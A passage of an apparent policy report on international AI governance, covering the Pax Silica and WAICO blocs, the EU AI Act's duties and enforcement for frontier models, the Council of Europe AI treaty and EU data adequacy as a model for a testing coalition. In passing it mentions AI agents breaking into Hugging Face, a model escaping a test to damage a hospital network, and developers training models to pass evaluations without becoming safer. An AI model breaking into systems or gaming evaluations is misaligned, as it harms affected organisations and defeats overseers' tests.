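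The signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) support "pro-innovation" regulation and plan joint research on energy, minerals and chips. They will explore exporting their AI technology together and want to expand access to computing power. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" and that its future would depend on who builds first, not on "who regulates first" (Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026)).

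Three months later, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed the Call for Control, which asks for mandatory testing before release. A government can favour both investment and safety tests without contradicting itself, but signing both texts was easy because neither imposed any obligations. The two positions would conflict only if a government had to delay a profitable model.

### The Panama pilot and the money

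Pax Silica's most concrete project is Pax Pass, a cargo-checking platform that will start with a pilot in Panama. If a company shipped a container of AI servers through a Panamanian port, the platform would compare the cargo manifest with customs declarations and shipping records, and use AI to estimate the risk of smuggling. Approved companies would get faster processing, leaving inspectors more time for suspicious shipments. If the pilot succeeds, other members can adopt the system.

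Such a platform could help expose smuggling, because software that compared exporters' and importers' records would quickly detect a gap like the one in server trade between Malaysia and China. But it would need customs data from both ends of the route, and the pilot covers neither Malaysia nor China. The platform would also give whoever runs it a detailed view of other countries' trade, and companies left off the approved list would want a way to appeal.

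In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund, and in June Helberg promised $50 million for Pax Pass. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that applications for Pax Pass closed on 20 August, but by mid-November the outlet could not confirm that anyone had received a grant. The official listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. That may be a clerical error, and the records the outlet searched may not include every award. Still, the government has announced much more money than it has been shown to have spent.

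The first industrial site is also at an early stage. The Philippines plans a 4,000-acre manufacturing centre, starting at New Clark City, and expects to sign a framework agreement by the end of 2026. Activists including Greta Thunberg oppose the centre, and the area's development has been accused of displacing farming and fishing communities, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). One of the few other projects is a training scheme for manufacturers at Stanford University. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* considers these efforts worthwhile but finds "few tangible outcomes" so far.

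On 15 November 2026, ten members (the seven original signatories plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) agreed in San Francisco on what they want to protect and resolved to set up working groups. Five are planned, including one on security and resilience. The declaration, printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), covers technologies whose theft or transfer would give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. It also mentions technologies whose "misuse" could threaten members' security. A working group could use that word to justify taking up dangerous models, but most of the text is about keeping technology and infrastructure away from hostile actors.

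### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. He warned that AI was becoming a "monopoly" and offered other countries training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, according to Outlook Business's *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, signed on 16 July 2026, creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It is meant to promote cooperation on AI and steer the technology in a beneficial, safe and fair direction (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). The RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists more practical functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*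 (2026): aligning technical standards, making different systems work together and supporting open-source software.

A treaty gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, which Helberg describes as "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". Treaties can create a governing council, voting rules and compulsory contributions. When China's foreign ministry announced the signing, it did not mention any of these, or any power to inspect companies or penalise members.

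A month before the signing, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored 15 AI institutions and agreements on their formal structure. Each could earn up to five points, for having a published charter, permanent staff, its own funding, a set way of voting and clarity about who belongs. WAICO scored one out of five, while the European Union's AI Act scored five. Signing the agreement should have raised WAICO's score, since it now has a founding treaty and a list of signatories. But the ministry's announcement did not answer the researchers' most important questions, which were who would pay and who would decide.

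It is also unclear when the agreement takes effect. The ministry already calls the signatories founding members, but treaties that create organisations usually enter into force only after a set number of governments ratify them, often with their parliaments' approval. The ministry did not give that number or name any country that had ratified. Until governments publish those details, it is safer to describe WAICO as a signed agreement than as a working agency.

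### Open to all, in principle

Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said in June 2026 that WAICO welcomed all parties (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*), but its founders did not include the United States, Canada, Britain or any European Union country. The founders from outside Africa and Asia were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026, *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*).

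Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). That brought the total to 37, slightly less than a fifth of the UN's membership. WAICO's signatories include Brazil and Indonesia, both large democracies. But China is the only signatory that builds models near the frontier, and the others would have little power to change its behaviour.

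There is no sign that China has turned anyone away, so WAICO's rules seem to be open, as claimed. But open rules don't make it a universal agency in practice, because countries also choose an organisation by its host and likely direction. American allies have obvious reasons to hesitate over one that China designed and that has its headquarters in Shanghai. António Guterres attended the signing and told a conference in Shanghai a day later that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)), which the UN's own Dialogue already gives them.

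Shared principles do little to hold WAICO together. The action plan that China published with its proposal endorses respect for sovereignty, development, fairness, open cooperation, and "safety and controllability". Guey and colleagues note that a country need not accept any political model to join. Respect for sovereignty is a shared value that appeals to governments that dislike foreign criticism, but a member could hardly be expelled for how it treated its own citizens. Poorer countries have a more practical reason to join, since China can supply models, training and technical help that they can't produce themselves. China gains support for its technical standards and its claim to lead.

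### What members owe on safety

Signing Pax Silica's texts does not oblige a government to test models, admit auditors or publicly report incidents. The original declaration calls "trustworthy systems" essential without defining them. WAICO's founders also name safety as an aim, but the published summaries of their agreement describe no tests or reports. If either bloc had existed in its present form at the time of the Medicare breach, its announced commitments would not have required OpenAI or the American government to tell Australia sooner.

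The closest either bloc has come to verification is a proposal for tracking chips. In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, proposed a system that would continuously track where its American chips were, who controlled them and whether they were doing authorised work. The system would use cryptographic records instead of periodic audits, and G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries. A global agency would need similar hardware checks. But G42 designed the system itself and has a strong interest in passing its checks, so outsiders would have to examine the system before relying on it.

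China has pursued model testing outside WAICO. At a UN telecommunications summit in Geneva, about a week before the WAICO signing, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. WAICO could eventually take over this work, starting from its role in technical standards.

### A member of both

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading international institution on AI. In September he also signed the Call for Control. A country can evidently belong to both blocs for now, and the Pax Silica declaration does not prohibit it.

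Kazakhstan was not among the ten countries that signed in San Francisco. If the working groups begin to share sensitive information about chips, members may worry about a partner that also works closely with Beijing. Pax Silica might then develop an inner circle with stricter conditions, while wider membership remained mostly symbolic. For now, a middle-sized country can seek both American investment and Chinese training.

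### Rival blocs or trade groups?

Guey and colleagues read WAICO as the start of a second pole in AI governance. They scored each institution by adding the emphasis it placed on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the EU's AI Act −2, and the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0. Among the institutions and agreements open to every state, WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative scored highest, ahead of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics at +1. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is weaker because they judged WAICO by a founding statement and several of the others by negotiated legal texts.

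Their sample also left out Pax Silica, which doesn't fit their contrast between Western clubs based on rights and a Chinese body based on development. The American group screens partners by capability, and its texts cover growth far more than rights. In those respects it resembles WAICO more than it resembles the European institutions. The two blocs compete mostly over markets, technology and influence.

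In a speech that the Hudson Institute published, Helberg said that the United States must make sure "American-led systems are the global default". According to Brussels Report (2026), he also told the *Financial Times* that Pax Silica would help shape an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. He objects to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thinks leads countries to duplicate one another's investments.

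Turbov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that focusing on two powers misses most of what is happening. His project analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the UN, NATO, the African Union and the G20. He expected the bodies to split along political lines, but they had similar priorities, such as accountability, data protection and help for workers. Their methods differed, for instance on transparency. The Southeast Asian association ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, while the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that governments can accept different methods if those methods protect people equally well.

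This is good evidence that the world has not divided into two camps on the everyday uses of AI, but weaker evidence about frontier models. Documents can cover the same topic while their writers disagree about what to do. Guey and colleagues cite an earlier review of 84 ethics guidelines that found this. Telling a patient that a hospital uses AI also doesn't show a foreign government that a new model can't break into its power grid. To show that, governments would need tests that both sides trusted.

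Neither bloc has a system of safety rules yet, so it is too early to fear that the two will have incompatible ones. At present both serve mainly trade and development, and poorer countries may benefit from having two suppliers compete for them. But commercial choices can shape later rules. A country might build its data centres with Chinese chips, run Chinese models and adopt WAICO's technical standards. If the United States later refuses to accept test results from that system, the country will have to pay for a second set of tests or lose access to American partners. A split that began in procurement would then affect governance. WAICO's work on standards and Pax Silica's plan for joint exports both make that outcome somewhat more likely, and having to choose between two blocs could also change countries' reasons for joining either one.

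Agreeing early on common test methods would reduce the danger with little political difficulty, but neither bloc includes both of the countries whose agreement matters most, since China is outside Pax Silica and the United States is outside WAICO. If an American model escaped from a test and damaged a Chinese hospital's network, officials in Washington and Beijing would need to speak within hours, and neither organisation would give them a way to do it. The direct AI dialogue that the two governments discussed setting up in September 2026 is therefore more important for frontier safety than its modest beginnings suggest. It could start with emergency contacts and a shared definition of a serious incident, which would not require either side to open its laboratories or change its policy on chips.

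## European rules on audit, transparency and privacy

The European Union requires companies that offer frontier AI in its 27 member states to test their models and report incidents, wherever the companies are based. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that don't comply. Its leverage comes from a market of about 450 million people. By contrast, members of Pax Silica and WAICO have no obligation to one another to test models or report incidents.

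The EU also has long experience of deciding which foreign countries to trust with personal data, because its privacy law limits the export of that data to countries that don't protect it well. The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, has written treaties on privacy and AI that countries on other continents can join.

### A developer in Seoul crosses the threshold

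The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It includes rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", meaning that their reach or failures could seriously damage health, safety, security or fundamental rights across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

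Suppose a company in Seoul plans to train a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, the run will use about 4 × 10²⁵ operations and cross the threshold on the fifteenth day. The company has no office in Europe, but the Act will apply if it offers the model to customers there, whether it sells access over the internet or provides a download. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers providers whether or not they are based in the Union.

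Under the text of the Act published by the Council of the EU, the company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. A company that has reserved 20,000 chips for two months knows well in advance that it will cross the threshold, so the notice could fall due before training has finished. The company may argue that its model is less capable than its size suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

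The Commission can also add a smaller model to the list if that model is as capable as the leading ones, and it must adjust the threshold when technology changes. Both provisions help as training becomes more efficient, but the Commission first has to learn that an efficient small model exists.

Before the model goes on sale, the Seoul company, like any company based outside the EU, must appoint a representative in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the representative has reason to think that the company is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately report its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

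The documents describe the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. The company gives them to the AI Office on request, and gives a different set to businesses that build products on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with European copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The summary is one of the few items the public will see. The Act mostly requires disclosure to the regulator, and a company can comply without publishing its safety test results.

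Four further duties apply because the model is above the threshold:

- The company must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave or get round its safeguards.
- It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development.
- It must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
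- It must protect both the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act doesn't require an independent audit, so the company's own staff may do all the testing. The company also doesn't need a licence to release the model. The Commission instead relies on its power to investigate and punish.

The duty to consider risks from development goes further than the Call for Control, and it might have been relevant to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But a developer that never intends to offer a model in Europe does not have this duty, however dangerous its experiments are.

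The rule for adapted models leaves another gap. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a business that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which would be about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations for the Seoul model. This spares thousands of small businesses a lot of paperwork. But most adaptation takes far less computation, so a firm could remove a model's safeguards, or make it more dangerous in some other ways that need little computation, without becoming its legal provider.

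### What the AI Office can demand

If the AI Office doubts the Seoul company's account, it can ask for more documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. A scientific panel that advises the AI Office can start this process with a formal alert, and businesses that use the model can lodge complaints.

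The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives the details of such an evaluation. Evaluators may get access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. Their access can match that of the company's own employees. This is far more than evaluators usually have through a public interface, where they can only send questions and read the answers.

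The Commission may also order the company to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. A company that could read the test questions in its logs would learn which dangers the evaluators were looking for, and it could train the model to pass the tests without making it safer.

The regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence but may leave the Commission short of qualified experts. Few evaluators outside the companies can test a frontier model well, and many of those who can have worked for a developer. European officials also want companies to hire outside evaluators, and the more they do so, the fewer evaluators will be free of recent contracts.

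A provider that breaks the rules, gives misleading information or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Seoul company's turnover were €2 billion, the limit would be €60 million. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the limit for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The provider gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

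These steps could take years, so the regulation also permits urgent interim measures. If a model seems to break the Act and threatens serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can keep it off the market before opening formal proceedings. A coalition that wanted the power to block dangerous models could copy much of this procedure. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 came without detailed reasons, whereas the Commission would need at least an initial finding that a company had broken the Act.

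These measures work well against a company with European customers to lose, but they would work badly against the outsider in the earlier example, which trained a model abroad and published the weights. Offering the weights for download in Europe would bring that developer under the Act, whose open-source exemptions don't apply above the threshold. But a developer with no European income could ignore the fine, and nobody could recall the weights. The Commission also has no right to send officials into a data centre in another country without that country's consent.

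The Act might not have helped Australia after the Medicare breach either, because it defines a serious incident largely by its harm, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Even if the breach had qualified, OpenAI would have reported it to EU authorities rather than the Australian government.

### The code of practice and outside evaluators

The Act's duties are broad, so independent experts wrote a voluntary code that gives companies a detailed way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation.

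The safety chapter adds the independent audit that the Act leaves out. Signatories agree to have qualified outside evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They also agree to give some outside researchers free access to the model after release.

The promise of outside evaluation has two exceptions. A company may skip the evaluation if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip it if it searched early for an evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found nobody qualified.

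Both exceptions are reasonable, since a developer shouldn't have to commission a full audit for every small update or wait indefinitely when no evaluator is available. But the developer makes the initial judgement about whether an exception applies, and it also picks the evaluator. Anthropic's proposal for American law would take the choice of evaluator away from developers, which would be harder to introduce than the code's approach but also harder to abuse.

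The code is also more exact about when to report incidents. Signatories should send a first report within two days if a model has contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of its weights. The deadline is ten days for a death and 15 for other serious harm to people, property or fundamental rights.

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European firms whose models probably don't reach the threshold. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest of the code for "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta didn't sign any of the code and said Europe was going "down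 the wrong path".

No Chinese company is on the list of signatories. The Act still applies to Chinese models offered in Europe, but their developers have not promised outside evaluation. Companies that sign are still subject to the regulator. The Digital Omnibus, an EU law of July 2026 that amended the Act, describes the codes as having "limited legal effect". The main benefit of signing is convenience. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, companies that do not sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer them in more detail.

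Refusing to sign therefore puts Meta at some disadvantage, though probably not enough to change its mind. The other large American developers signed, which is evidence that companies will accept outside evaluation when a binding law backs it. But several of them had published safety policies and worked with outside testers before the code existed, so the code doesn't fully explain their willingness.

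### What applies in late 2026

The Digital Omnibus mainly deferred the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or grading students, which were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise those companies.

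The deferral did not affect the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out. Headlines about Europe delaying its AI law are therefore misleading about frontier AI.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; rules on disclosing chatbots and deepfakes |
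| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without consent; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as education and employment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

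Staffing at the AI Office has not kept up with the law. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the most powerful models as small. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus gave the office more work, including responsibility for many AI products that a company builds on its own model. It also required the Commission to provide adequate resources but did not set a number.

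The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests how fast it might act on AI. The main duties on the largest platforms began in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, Musk's social network, but it did not impose a fine, of €120 million, until December 2025. In January 2026 it opened another investigation into X, over sexual images made with xAI's Grok, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Two years from first proceedings to fine is reasonable for a regulator facing a rich company's lawyers, but developers can release several generations of frontier models in that time, so the information requests and interim measures probably matter more than the fines.

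### Do companies take European rules abroad?

If companies followed European rules everywhere, the EU could raise standards worldwide without negotiating. Anu Bradford, a legal scholar at Columbia University, called this the "Brussels effect". It works when companies can't afford to give up the European market and find it cheaper to make one product to the strictest standard than to make different versions for different markets.

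Microsoft and Facebook responded differently when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights, such as the right to see and delete one's data, to consumers around the world. That same year, Facebook moved the contracts of about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America from its Irish subsidiary to the United States, where the regulation would not protect them. Facebook could separate its users by contract at little cost, and it earned its money from their data.

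AI companies have also separated Europe from other markets. In 2024 Meta withheld an image-processing model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. After the outcry over Grok in January 2026, X blocked all users from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, but it blocked the generation of new images of that kind only in countries where they were illegal. Regulators in several countries had complained, so the worldwide block on editing can't be credited to Europe alone.

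The case for a Brussels effect is stronger for duties that apply to training. A developer can turn off a feature in France with a few lines of code, but training a separate European version of a frontier model would be expensive. If a company in Seoul secures its model's weights and tests whether the model gives help with pathogens to meet European rules, its customers in Brazil also benefit. But the company could still release the model in Brazil months before completing the European paperwork, or turn on a safeguard only for European users.

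Governments can also copy the rules. Like the European rules, South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative and sets safety duties above a compute threshold. The Korean threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so the Seoul company's model would fall under the European safety duties but not the Korean ones. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 15 days. It resembles the European code but grew out of an earlier Californian bill. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is much smaller than Europe's.

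Other governments have moved away from the EU's approach. A Canadian bill that treated risky uses similarly lapsed in January 2025, and the American federal scheme of June 2026 is voluntary. The EU has also deferred its high-risk rules, which gives other legislatures a reason to wait.

European law probably strengthens testing and record-keeping for any frontier model that its developer wants to sell in Europe, and some of that helps people elsewhere. But it doesn't give other countries the test results. A regulator in Nairobi, for example, has no right to get a Seoul company's documents from the AI Office, because the AI Act treats them as confidential.

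### The Council of Europe's convention

Unlike European law, a treaty can give other countries a formal place in a system of rules. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It was the first international treaty on AI meant to bind the countries that join.

The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human dignity, equality and privacy, and that nobody uses them to undermine elections, courts or other democratic institutions. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must have enough information to challenge its use, and a way to complain. Governments must also have a process for assessing risks, and must consider whether to ban some uses.

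The three principles in its title make the convention the clearest working example of a values-based coalition with a legal text. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in the negotiations, including the United States, Japan, Mexico and Australia, and all of them may sign. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees. A single party could therefore veto a candidate because it considered that country undemocratic, or for any other reason.

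The convention's principles are firm, but its duties have many exceptions. It doesn't cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international law. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. An unreleased frontier model would often fall under one of these exceptions.

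The hardest question in the negotiations was whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States and several other countries wanted to limit it to governments, while the European Commission wanted companies included. The compromise covers public authorities and companies working for them. For all other companies, each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's rules directly or take "other appropriate measures". The EU can cite the AI Act, but another government might cite a voluntary scheme, and the other parties could do little more than criticise it.

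Parties must report to a conference of all the parties on what they have done, first within two years of joining and regularly after that. Each must also have an independent national body to oversee compliance. There are no international inspectors, model tests or fines. A government could not learn from the reports whether a foreign model could break into its power grid.

Ten parties signed the treaty on the first day: the EU, Britain, the United States, Israel, Norway, Iceland, Moldova, Georgia, Andorra and San Marino. Others, including Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine, had signed by mid-2025. But the treaty takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and none had done so a year after it opened for signature. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but the current administration prefers voluntary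 rules and is unlikely to ratify.

Georgia also signed China's WAICO agreement in 2026. Neither text forbids signing the other, but Georgia's decision to sign both suggests that a government can join a treaty about democracy without committing to a bloc of democracies.

### How Europe decides whom to trust with data

EU privacy law sets a more demanding test for foreign countries and rewards those that pass by letting companies send them personal data freely. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission must first find that a country protects the data adequately. Its protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though its laws need not be the same.

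The Commission looks at a country's whole legal system, including whether the country respects the rule of law and human rights, when its police and intelligence agencies can read personal data, whether an independent authority enforces the rules, and whether foreigners can go to court. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and can suspend or repeal it.

By 2025 the EU had judged that about fifteen countries and territories protect personal data adequately, including Japan, South Korea, Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and Britain. Some decisions are partial, such as Canada's, which covers only commercial organisations. Companies can still send personal data to other countries, but they usually need special contracts and must check whether local law would make those contracts ineffective.

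Countries have changed their own privacy rules to qualify for an EU adequacy decision, which lets personal data move to them from Europe without further safeguards. Japan adopted extra protections for European data before its decision in 2019. South Korea gave its privacy regulator more independence in 2020 and qualified the following year. Few other international arrangements persuade governments to change their laws without a treaty. An adequacy decision benefits any bank, airline or cloud company that moves European data to the country.

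The United States has been the most difficult case. In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, under which American companies promised to follow a list of privacy principles. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook could not protect his data from this surveillance. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never properly established that American law offered adequate protection, and struck down Safe Harbour.

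The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. In July 2020 the court also struck it down, again in a case that began with Schrems. It found that American surveillance law didn't limit the collection of Europeans' data to what was strictly necessary. It also found that the ombudsperson meant to hear complaints was not independent enough and could not bind the intelligence agencies. The more than 5,000 companies that had relied on Privacy Shield got no grace period.

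A third arrangement followed in 2023, after President Biden ordered new limits on surveillance and created a special court for complaints. The EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, and the French politician who brought the case appealed. Much of the arrangement depends on an executive order, which any president could revoke.

The Commission twice approved an important partner that didn't meet the standard, and independent judges corrected it both times. The Commission had strong reasons to be lenient, since cutting off data to the United States would have hurt European businesses too. Without the court, the test would probably have become a formality for large trading partners.

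### How Convention 108 left Europe

The Council of Europe's older privacy treaty, Convention 108, is a better guide to how its AI treaty might spread. It opened for signature in 1981 and took effect in 1985. Its basic principles say that organisations should, among other things, collect personal data fairly and for a stated purpose, keep it accurate and let people see what is held about them.

For decades only European countries belonged to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Uruguay became the first non-European party in 2013, 32 years after the treaty opened. Mauritius, Senegal, Tunisia, Cabo Verde, Mexico, Argentina and Morocco joined over the next six years or so, bringing the total to 55. Joining helps a country's case for an adequacy decision, because the European Commission must take membership into account. It also lets a smaller country show foreign businesses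 that it has a recognised privacy law.

The treaty spread partly because it required little of its parties. It has no inspectors or court of its own. When the Council of Europe opened a stronger version for signature in 2018, with duties to report data breaches and tighter supervision, many existing parties were slow to ratify it. By 2025 the new version still lacked the 38 ratifications it needed to take effect.

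Convention 108 has also kept a member that no longer shares the others' values. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 for invading Ukraine, but Russia remained a party to the convention. Keeping Russia in may be sensible for a privacy treaty, since Russians are better off with some protection than none. A coalition that shared test results for dangerous models would need a quick way to remove a member, and it should agree on the procedure in advance.

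### Adequacy as an admission test for an AI coalition

An AI coalition could borrow the adequacy test. Members would check whether a candidate's law required tests of frontier models, whether a regulator had access to those models and enough skilled staff, and whether companies had to report incidents. A country could pass without copying another country's statute, and might then get chips, access to advanced models, or the right to see other members' test results.

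An adequacy system like the EU's would fill a gap in Amodei's proposal, which leaves open who would judge candidate countries. The EU system has published criteria, a body that applies them and a court that can overrule that body. Partial adequacy decisions would also help, because a neutral country could join for safety testing alone.

The largest problem is that the United States, the member the coalition needs most, would fail the standard because its federal testing scheme is voluntary. The founders could lower the standard, as the Commission did twice for data, or admit companies individually, as the present data arrangement with the United States does. OpenAI and Anthropic might each accept audits by contract, and members would then treat them as if they came from an approved country.

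Admitting individual American companies to a coalition would be quick, because it would not depend on Congress. But a company's promise can't override its own government, and Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield failed for this reason. The American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers regardless of their contracts. A coalition could not rely on American companies for long unless the American government also made promises.

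Adequacy decisions also depend on a central authority. The Commission decides for all 27 member states, and one court makes the final ruling. Thirty independent countries would have to create something similar or let each member decide for itself, in which case Japan might accept a candidate that France rejects. Foreign governments also have no vote on the EU's standard, so a coalition that copied the process would again face Jordan Ryan's objection about legitimacy.

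Speed is another difficulty. The Commission has approved only about fifteen places in 25 years, partly because it studies each legal system in detail. Privacy law changes slowly enough for a review every four years, but a regulator that could test last year's AI models might be unable to test this year's. An AI coalition would therefore have to check its members' practical skills about once a year, and joint test exercises could do this better than a review of statutes.

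Adequacy is a promising way to decide which countries may join a coalition, provided that the founders accept an independent judge who can rule against them. It would be a poor substitute for verification, because a finding that a country has good laws is evidence about its courts and regulators, but can't show what happened in a particular training run.

### Where privacy limits an audit

Privacy law also affects what auditors can see after a coalition has formed. The July 2026 amendments confirm that EU data protection law applies to personal data that companies and regulators handle under the AI Act.

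The strictest rule concerns tests for discrimination. To test whether a model discriminates by ethnicity or health, a tester may need data about those traits, which European law specially protects. The amended Act lets a developer use such data for this purpose if nothing else will work. But the data must not be "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", and the developer must delete it after correcting the bias.

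An outside auditor seems to be one of those other parties. The auditor could read the developer's report and repeat the test with invented data, but could not check the original records. A developer might try to solve this by hiring the auditor as a contractor working under its instructions, but that would make the auditor less independent and defeat much of the purpose of an outside audit.

Records of users' conversations raise a similar problem. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, investigators would want logs of what the agent did and what its user asked for. Those logs could contain patients' names, and chatbot conversations often include confessions, medical worries and business secrets. European law lets investigators see personal data if they have a proper legal reason, but only as much as the task requires.

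Removing names from conversation logs helps protect users' privacy. In January 2026 an American judge upheld an order for OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations that were suing it over copyright. Auditors could receive logs in the same form, or read them on a secure computer at the developer's office. Neither method fully protects privacy, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town may identify someone even without a name.

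A model's weights can also be personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people can sometimes extract the data from it. If a French developer sent such a model to a government laboratory in a country without an adequacy decision, it might need a special contract or another legal basis for the transfer. Members of a testing coalition would save trouble by settling the legal basis before they exchanged models.

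These limits matter much less in tests for the most dangerous abilities. An evaluator checking whether a model can help design a pathogen writes the questions and doesn't need anyone's private conversations. A company that cites privacy to refuse such a test is probably making an excuse. It has a better case when an auditor asks for logs in bulk.

Deletion is the harder problem for investigators. European law requires companies to erase personal data they no longer need. OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach, so a developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of the breach left to show the Australians. Any agreement on incident reports should therefore set a minimum period for keeping records of what AI agents do and strictly limit who may read them.

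## G7 reporting and the network of government testing institutes

The G7's Hiroshima AI Process and an international network of government institutes both began among like-minded states. Under the G7 process, companies publish reports about their own safety practices. In the network, technical staff from nine countries and the European Union work out how to test AI models, and sometimes test them together. Unlike the European Commission, neither arrangement can order a company to open its model to testers.

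### The Hiroshima code and its questionnaire

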